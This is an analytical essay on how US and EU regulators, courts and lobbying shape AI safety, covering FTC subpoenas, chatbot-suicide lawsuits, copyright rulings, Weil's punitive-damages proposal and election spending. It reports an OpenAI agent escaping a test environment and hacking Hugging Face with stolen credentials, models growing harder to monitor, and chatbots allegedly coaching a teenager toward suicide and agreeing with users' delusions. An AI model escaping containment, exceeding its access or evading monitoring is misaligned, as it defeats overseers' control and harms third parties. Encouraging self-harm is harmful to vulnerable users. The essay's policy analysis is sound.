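The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

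The FTC needed no new law for this because it can already act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

If a developer tells customers that its AI agents can't reach systems they haven't been given access to, when its own staff have already recorded three cases in which they did, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. It would have a harder case against a developer that warned its customers accurately and released the model anyway. Public promises, such as those in the White House Accord, therefore give the FTC more to enforce.

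Starting an investigation takes little agreement. Once the FTC's commissioners have approved one, a single commissioner can sign a demand for documents. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

Changing a company's behaviour usually takes much longer. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, many companies settle and accept an order, often lasting 20 years, with penalties for each later violation. Such an order could require regular outside audits of a developer's safety claims. The investigation itself may have an effect sooner, since Anthropic has said it could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

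### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information, and if the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Neither national governments nor the European Parliament votes on these steps or on a decision to restrict or withdraw a model.

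EU law gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. The AI Office works from a published law, and signatories of the EU's code of practice also know in advance what the office will check. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings with the developer and let it respond. The EU's courts can then cancel or change the fine.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. In one incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

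These questions are useful, but the companies are best placed to know whether their answers are complete. An open letter from three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about test results and computing power. It also called on the AI Office to use all of its powers if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The first request may do more for safety, since a regulator that can't verify a company's answers will struggle to justify a fine in court.

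The AI Office isn't very open about its enforcement either. It briefed an advisory forum on the subject on 16 November, but the European Commission's official account, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, gives no details.

### How ordinary US rulemaking works

To bind a whole industry, a US agency normally has to write a regulation. It publishes a draft with its legal basis and invites anyone to comment. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule that explains its choices and answers the important objections. Companies can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its authority, ignored a serious problem or skipped a required step.

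White House reviewers normally have up to 90 days to review a rule before the draft comes out and another 90 before the final version. If they use all of that time, the public gets 60 days to comment, and the rule takes effect 30 days after publication, the process takes 270 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. By comparison, Commerce withdrew Fable and allowed it back in 19 days.

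| Action | Who decides | When it takes effect | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce officials | Immediately | Ask Commerce to reconsider, or bring a limited range of claims in court |
| White House request | White House officials | When the company agrees | Refuse, and risk a binding order |
| FTC demand for documents | One commissioner, once the FTC has approved the investigation | By a deadline the FTC sets | Ask the FTC to narrow it, or refuse and wait for a court |
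| AI Office request for information | Commission officials | By a deadline they set | Contest a later fine in the EU's courts |
| Ordinary US regulation | The agency, after White House review | Usually after a year or more | Comment on the draft, then sue |

The slower procedure benefits safety as well as companies. It lets independent researchers point out that a proposed test is easy to cheat. A later administration generally has to go through the same steps to repeal the rule, and has to give reasons that a court will accept.

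### The end of Chevron deference

Agencies used to have an advantage when companies challenged their regulations. Under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, a court had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable, even if the judges would have read it differently. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a law that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that motors of one to three horsepower weren't small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards.

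The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves how a statute is best read, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them, so the manufacturers would have a better chance today.

This affects AI more than most industries because agencies often have to apply old statutes to it. The FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, for example, dates from 1938. If the FTC wrote a rule calling it "unfair" to release a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, a court would now decide for itself whether the statute supports that reading, instead of deferring to any reasonable one. An agency that expects to lose in court may not write the rule.

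Congress can avoid much of the problem in new laws. LawAI suggests explicitly giving an agency discretion over a term, for instance by letting the Commerce Department define "frontier model". A court would then ask whether the definition fell within that discretion, rather than whether it was the best one.

The 2024 ruling that ended Chevron deference did little to restrain Commerce in June. Deference matters only when a court rules on a case, and the law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for rulemaking and court review. The ruling made public regulations easier to overturn, but it doesn't help anyone challenge a request that a company has accepted. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. An administration that wants control over releases therefore has a reason to keep its system informal.

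### What fast action can do for safety

Regulators and the executive can stop a dangerous model more quickly than anyone at the other stages. If a tester discovered that a new model could reliably help an amateur make a nerve agent, an official with emergency powers might be able to stop it the same day, while a standards committee or a legislature could not. It also takes few people to prompt such a decision. A report from one company, reportedly Amazon, started the process that took Fable offline.

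Because this power is concentrated, it is also easy to use for other purposes. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When Commerce acted in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated. At the time the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the theory that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. However, OpenAI received a request before launching its model, while Anthropic received a binding order after its model was already out. Conner raises the possibility of a president giving one party's committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other's.

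Executive decisions are also easy to reverse. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used emergency powers to make AI developers report safety information, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of advanced models to its export-control list, and the department rescinded it under Trump that May. A developer planning several years ahead can reasonably expect current policies to change again, so it has less reason to build expensive safety systems around them.

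The framework also does little about open models, whose weights anyone can download. It explicitly doesn't restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the system depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and "China doesn't care about that". *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Even a legally sound order couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

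Many critics of the June action still want the government to be able to block a release. Anthropic supported such a power in its statement on the day it switched off Fable, but asked for a transparent process set out in statute. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the details of their tests classified but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face review.

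A statute could preserve most of the speed by letting an official suspend a model immediately for, say, 14 days, and requiring the government to show a judge its evidence if it wanted longer. In the Fable case, that would have put the disputed jailbreak before a judge by 26 June, in a closed hearing if necessary. But Congress would have to pass such a law, and the president would have to sign it, giving up some of the freedom he has now.

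## Lawsuits and court rulings

Regulators can act quickly, but nobody can make them act, whereas a lawsuit needs only one person who claims an injury. Megan Garcia didn't need a new statute or an agency's help to sue the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Seven months later, a single judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

Courts take much longer to agree on what the law means. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other trial judges, and a higher court rules only if someone appeals. In one copyright case, more than six years passed before a US appeals court decided whether a company could train a legal search tool on a rival's text.

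### The steps of a civil suit

The plaintiff files a complaint that sets out what happened and why it was unlawful. In a US federal court she needs standing, meaning the defendant caused her a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Someone who merely believes that a new model is dangerous can't sue over it. Consumer protection statutes let state attorneys general sue over misleading claims without showing an injury of their own.

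The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would amount to a legal claim. A plaintiff who gets past this step hasn't proved anything, but she can usually obtain the company's emails and test results and question its staff under oath. This stage, which American lawyers call discovery, is expensive and can embarrass a company whatever the final result.

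After disclosure, the judge can decide the case without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. Otherwise it goes to trial unless the two sides settle, which they usually do. Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI betrayed its founding mission as a charity is one of the few AI cases sent to trial. A federal judge refused to throw it out in January 2026 and ordered a jury trial for April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

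The loser can appeal, and the appeal judges mostly consider whether the trial judge got the law right. Their ruling binds the courts below them, but not courts in other parts of the country.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had since rehired the founders. She relied mainly on product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for injuries from a defective design or a missing warning even if it took reasonable care. She also claimed negligence and deceptive business practices.

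Character.AI argued that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts. But she said only that she wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in its chats.

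Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, called the decision on the founders especially notable for later cases. A founder who might have to pay personally has more reason to listen to the company's safety staff.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case never reached a jury. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had to agree on terms, which they didn't disclose, but not on whether a chatbot is a product. That question remained open for other cases.

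Character.AI had already changed its service. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. The lawsuit was one of several pressures on the company. By November 2025, the Federal Trade Commission was asking chatbot companies about risks to children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. But the suit came first, and its publicity helped create the other pressures.

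### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. Their claims included product liability and negligence.

OpenAI's answer in November mainly disputed causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company counted more than 100 times ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help, and pointed to messages in which he described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. To win, a family has to show that the product's design caused a particular person's death, which is difficult when that person was already at risk, whereas a statute could require a safeguard without that proof.

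OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, before the court had decided the case. That September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

After more families sued, the Raines lost some control over the timing of their case. In November 2025 seven other plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle all the similar suits against OpenAI in California. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants, product and legal questions, and that separate judges might give inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, combined 12 cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over.

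The plaintiffs in these cases apply traditional product liability to a new technology, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The alleged defects include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. If a jury found one of these features defective, every chatbot company would have to reconsider it.

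Even with the California cases coordinated, a federal court may reach different conclusions about the same conversations. One of the 12 cases concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. His own estate sued separately in federal court. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt that suit because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

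### The states' lawsuits

Early in 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts cover deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into ChatGPT.

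Much of Florida's case compares OpenAI's marketing with ChatGPT's record. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured parents the product was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing users' healthcare in advertisements that didn't mention it could be wrong. A deception claim like this is easier to prove than one about a death, because the state doesn't have to show what caused a particular person's injury.

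PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, so the maximum total depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $500,000 if the court counted 50 misleading advertisements, and $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misled users.

The parties spent the first few months of Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI disputing which court should hear it. Florida had relied only on state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, but OpenAI still tried to move the case to federal court. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge sent the case back in September.

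Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Texas has since sued as well. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge in the eight states' suits is making unfounded claims of safety. They think the suits closely resemble the states' claims against Meta over social media, which Meta settled in August.

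None of these attorneys general needed the others' consent, whereas a legislator with the same complaint would have needed a majority in two houses and a governor's signature. But the courts may disagree with one another. If OpenAI won in seven states and lost in Iowa, for example, it would have to choose between changing ChatGPT only there and changing it for everyone.

The suit closest to catastrophic risk is California's, which concerns the July hack of Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Bonta, who had been encouraged by OpenAI's response a year earlier, sued the company on 16 November. He argues that developing such models without the necessary safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its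 practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack.

Public nuisance law fits California's purpose in its case against OpenAI because it lets a court order a company to remove a danger before more people are harmed. But courts have disagreed sharply about the theory. Californian counties and cities used it to sue lead paint makers in 2000. They won $1.15 billion at trial in 2014 and settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years of litigation. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected the theory in 2021 in the state's case against an opioid manufacturer.

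### Copyright and disagreement between judges

Copyright suits are further along than the chatbot cases, and the early rulings conflicted. The central question is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying harmed the market for the original.

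| Case | Filed | Trial judge's ruling on fair use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | May 2020 | February 2025: not fair use | 57 months |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | June 2025: fair use, on the evidence presented | 24 months |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025: fair use for training, but not for keeping pirated books | 10 months |

Two judges of the same California court ruled two days apart in June 2025 on the use of books to train AI models. William Alsup thought that Anthropic's training was clearly transformative, and compared it to teaching children to write. Vince Chhabria, who had the case against Meta, said the comparison did not fit because a model can produce large numbers of competing books. He ruled for Meta only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, and said that the same copying would be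 illegal in many other cases. Other authors could therefore win nearly the same claim with better evidence.

Alsup's ruling led to a settlement much faster than it led to clear law. He found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and he let the authors sue as a group. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when infringement is wilful, so with about 480,000 books in the case, Anthropic faced between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025, less than three months after the ruling, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

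The largest payment so far was over how a company obtained its books, not over training on them. Other developers learned to avoid pirated libraries, but they still do not know whether they need a licence to train.

ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. The trial judge decided in 2023 that a jury should consider fair use, then changed his mind in 2025 and ruled against ROSS without a jury. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him on 29 September 2026. But it distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. ROSS had shut down in early 2021, before any of these rulings, because it couldn't afford the litigation.

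The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance. Some publishers held out for a better deal in the IETF's AI Preferences group because they expected help from the courts, and they are still waiting for that help.

### How standards and custom affect the duty of care

Courts can give legal weight to documents from the earlier stages. In a negligence case, the judge or jury must decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the obvious evidence is what other companies do. The leading American case on this evidence is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug operators didn't supply receivers.

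Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners responsible anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He said that courts ultimately decide which precautions are necessary.

In a later case, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so a developer that skips the test is careless, even if all its competitors skip it too.

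An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that it followed ISO/IEC 42001 or did what other signatories of the White House Accord did. Such documents can also count against a company, since breaking its own safety framework gives a plaintiff something simple to show a jury. (This is another reason for a company's lawyers to want a vague framework.)

The rule gives safety researchers some influence over companies that ignore them. Hand could blame the owners for not having radio receivers because the receivers were cheap and known to work by 1928, when the barges sank. Similarly, if researchers show that a safety test is effective and affordable, any developer will find it harder to defend skipping the test, even if no standards committee has adopted it.

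The EU is linking regulation and lawsuits more directly. Its revised product liability directive applies to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. An injured person could therefore use a breach of the AI Act to establish this presumption, though the company could try to rebut it.

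### When judges block AI laws

Judges can also block laws that a legislature has agreed on. In September 2024 California banned the distribution of deceptive AI-generated material about candidates around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued on the day Governor Newsom signed the law. Fifteen days later a federal judge blocked most of it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In January 2026 another federal judge blocked a similar law in Hawaii in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case brought by a satirical website. *Mapping AI Policy* explains that in both cases the judges thought the laws were broad enough to deter legitimate parody and satire.

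Courts can block a state AI law after legislators pass it, an obstacle its supporters may not have expected. Election deepfakes were one of the easier subjects for legislators to agree on, but the broad bans they favored were vulnerable in court because of that breadth.

Laws on frontier models are less open to free-speech challenges, but not immune. A rule that requires a developer to protect its model weights from theft has little to do with speech. Requirements to publish a safety framework are more vulnerable. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech, because that made them speak on controversial subjects. A report on whether a model can help to make a pathogen is more factual, so a court would probably be more lenient about a law requiring one. Legislators can make a law more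 likely to survive by asking for test results and procedures rather than opinions about risk.

### Access to European standards

European courts have also changed the standards stage. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling in March 2024. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for withholding them.

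The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 and any other standard cited under the AI Act. A small developer or a campaign group would no longer have to buy a document to find out what compliance involves. Hennessy and Mügge note that policymakers may like standards bodies partly because sensitive issues can be settled there away from public scrutiny, and this becomes harder if anyone can read the result.

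The ruling may also make standards harder to produce, because standards bodies earn part of their income from sales. Many European standards include text from ISO and IEC, which went to court in late 2024 to contest the Commission's release of such standards. The organisations that asked for the four standards waited more than five years for an answer. The ruling established a principle that the Commission and the standards bodies had no reason to concede in negotiation, but the court couldn't decide who will pay for the committees that write the standards.

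### What lawsuits can do for safety

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that no voluntary agreement would have produced. At the Musk trial, OpenAI's president had to read entries from his private diary to the jury. Florida quoted them in its complaint within four weeks, including one about whether the company could claim to be committed to its non-profit. The chatbot cases could likewise reveal internal test results and warnings from safety staff. The public may see only part of this material. In the Raine case, OpenAI (2025) gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, and the family chose to keep only some of them secret. If the parties settle before disclosure, the evidence may never emerge.

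Lawsuits also attach a financial cost to harm, and companies respond before they know how much they will have to pay. Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products while the cases against them were at an early stage. However, these changes were inexpensive and affected one group of users. A developer facing a suit might add parental controls in a month but would find it much harder to give up a profitable model.

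The main weakness of lawsuits is that somebody usually has to be hurt first. Even California's suit, which seeks to prevent future harm, followed a hack. This is tolerable when harms occur one at a time, since the first cases can make the product safer for later users, but not when a single misuse of a model could start a pandemic.

Causation would also be a problem there. The families of people shot at Florida State University in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would probably make the same argument. The developer's published tests for biological misuse would weaken that argument by showing that the company had foreseen the danger.

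### Weil's proposal on catastrophic risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way for lawsuits to reduce the risk of catastrophe before one happens. He starts from the limits of ordinary damages. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at over $850 billion. If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, taking the whole company would cover less than a tenth of the victims' losses. In the worst case, there might be no court left to hear the claim. A developer that considers only its legal liability will therefore spend too little on preventing disasters whose damages neither it nor an insurer could pay.

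Weil proposes making developers pay for this risk in smaller cases that do reach court. If an accident resulted from the kind of failure that could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. The amount would depend on how much uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

Suppose a release has a weakness with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, but a company worth $850 billion can expect to pay only $850,000 of it. The remaining $9.15 million is the uninsurable risk. Suppose the weakness also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident with $50 million of damage, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers. Punitive damages of $915 million in that case would make up the difference, because 1% of $915 million is $9.15 million.

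A safeguard that cost $5 million and removed both risks would save the company $1.35 million on average under ordinary liability ($500,000 for the smaller accident and $850,000 for the catastrophe), so it wouldn't be worth buying. With punitive damages, the average saving would rise to $10.5 million, and the company would have good reason to buy it.

Weil also proposes that courts treat the development of the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Governments would require developers to carry insurance, so that a company couldn't take large risks and then avoid paying for the harm by going bankrupt.

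One objection is that no jury can tell a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-thousand chance, an error that would multiply the award in the example above by a thousand. But regulators who set safety requirements have to make similar judgements, and ordinary damages in effect treat the uninsurable part of the risk as zero. Weil also sees an advantage in leaving the choice of precautions to developers, who know more about their systems than any official. These arguments support making damages reflect uninsurable risk more than they support any exact sum. A court might do better with a fixed scale based on the type of failure than with an estimate for each case.

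The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in the example is about 18 times. The court has sometimes also considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives supporters an argument for a higher ratio. Existing law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement for these cases. A trial judge could try this alone, but appeals would take years. A statute would be more secure, but getting a legislature to agree on one would again be a problem. Some states, including California, don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages, so the compulsory insurance would require changing the law there too.

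The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe and resembling it. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would never cause those smaller accidents. Weil replies that developers would take more care as soon as they expected courts to make such awards. That expectation would be weak until a court had made one. Weil doesn't present liability as a complete solution, and other rules would have to cover dangers that come without warning.

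Large awards for near misses would give companies a strong reason to hide them. If disclosing that an agent had escaped from a test could cost a developer $915 million, its lawyers would want as few written records as possible. Whistleblower protection and compulsory logs would help, and a court could reduce the award for a company that reported the incident promptly. Without those measures, Weil's proposal could deprive the public of some of the evidence that lawsuits are good at uncovering.

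## Where people and money go and where they could do most for safety

More than 3,500 lobbyists worked on AI in Washington in 2025, while a family can start a lawsuit with one lawyer. Of all the people, money and time that go into shaping AI rules, lobbying and elections are the best documented, because US law makes people report them. Work on standards, company commitments and lawsuits leaves much thinner records, so the published figures exaggerate the share that goes into legislation.

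### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Lobbying firms in Washington received almost $130 million in 2025 for work that included AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Firms don't have to divide their fees by subject, so if a client pays $100,000 for lobbying on AI, taxes and trade, the total includes all of it. The total also leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists.

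Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports that Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall. The first figure leaves out lobbying by Microsoft's own staff and the second covers every subject, so neither is the total it spent on AI lobbying.

Trends are uncertain too. Oprysko puts the firms' AI revenue for that quarter at more than $53 million, up 36% on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for early 2025. Bloomberg Government gives a lower figure, a "record" $37.2 million, for the end of 2025. The two analyses probably counted differently, so joining them into one series would be a mistake.

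*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federally registered lobbyists. Someone who mentioned AI in a single filing counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. The number of clients also depends on the method. The report found more than 1,000, while Truthout reports a count of 774 by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics.

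Many lobbyists have several clients, so the Public Citizen report also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the other 18%.

Organisations in both the 82% and the 18% have varied aims, so the split doesn't show how many oppose or favour safety rules. The recording industry's trade association, which spent over $1 million on lobbyists in 2025, wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies. Anthropic lobbies partly on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A university may only want research grants.

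POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These figures cover every issue the companies lobby on and more than one stage of rule-setting, since the same lobbyists visit members of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department.

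Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry spends about €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions. They added up companies' entries in the EU's lobbying register, where companies report their own spending. The total covers all digital policy.

### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. (A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate its spending with candidates.) Leading the Future opposes stricter regulation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund it, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, supports stronger rules.

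Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for The Intercept shortly before the vote, analysed the filings of the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First supported him, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost.

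The two sides were much closer in election spending than in lobbying. By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those favouring lighter regulation $22 million, according to a Transformer count reported by Fortune (2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It found that AI developers and a few individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't name their donors. Much of that money may still be unspent. Leading the Future's network reported having $34 million left in October.

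It's also easy to count the same money twice or to miss some of it. Leading the Future moved $20 million to two affiliated groups in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up what each group received would inflate the total by that much. The tracking site Citation Needed lists $24.7 million of direct election spending by the network's three super PACs as of July, but that figure excludes an affiliated non-profit.

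Election results are a poor guide to what the money achieved, because win rates depend on whether a group backs likely winners and how its preferred party does that year. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans with support from AI super PACs lost in November. The spending may also influence politicians outside the races it targets. A legislator who saw $21 million spent on Bores's race might think harder before sponsoring a similar bill, or might decide that AI is a good way to get attention.

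### Effort at the other stages

Standards work depends mostly on people's time, which their employers usually pay for. JTC 21 has over 1,000 members, but a membership list doesn't show how much time each member gives. If 200 of them gave one day a week, the committee would have the equivalent of 40 full-time staff. If each of Washington's AI lobbyists also spent one day a week on AI, they would equal 714 full-time lobbyists. The real shares of time could be very different.

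The UK gave £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI Security Institute, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. Both figures are old, and much of the institutes' work is testing models rather than writing rules.

Safety charities in the United States file tax returns that show their total spending, but not how much they spent on a state bill and how much on a standards committee. Spending on litigation is even harder to measure, because lawyers for injured families often work for a share of any award and AI companies don't have to publish what they pay to defend a particular case.

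### The case for more work on standards

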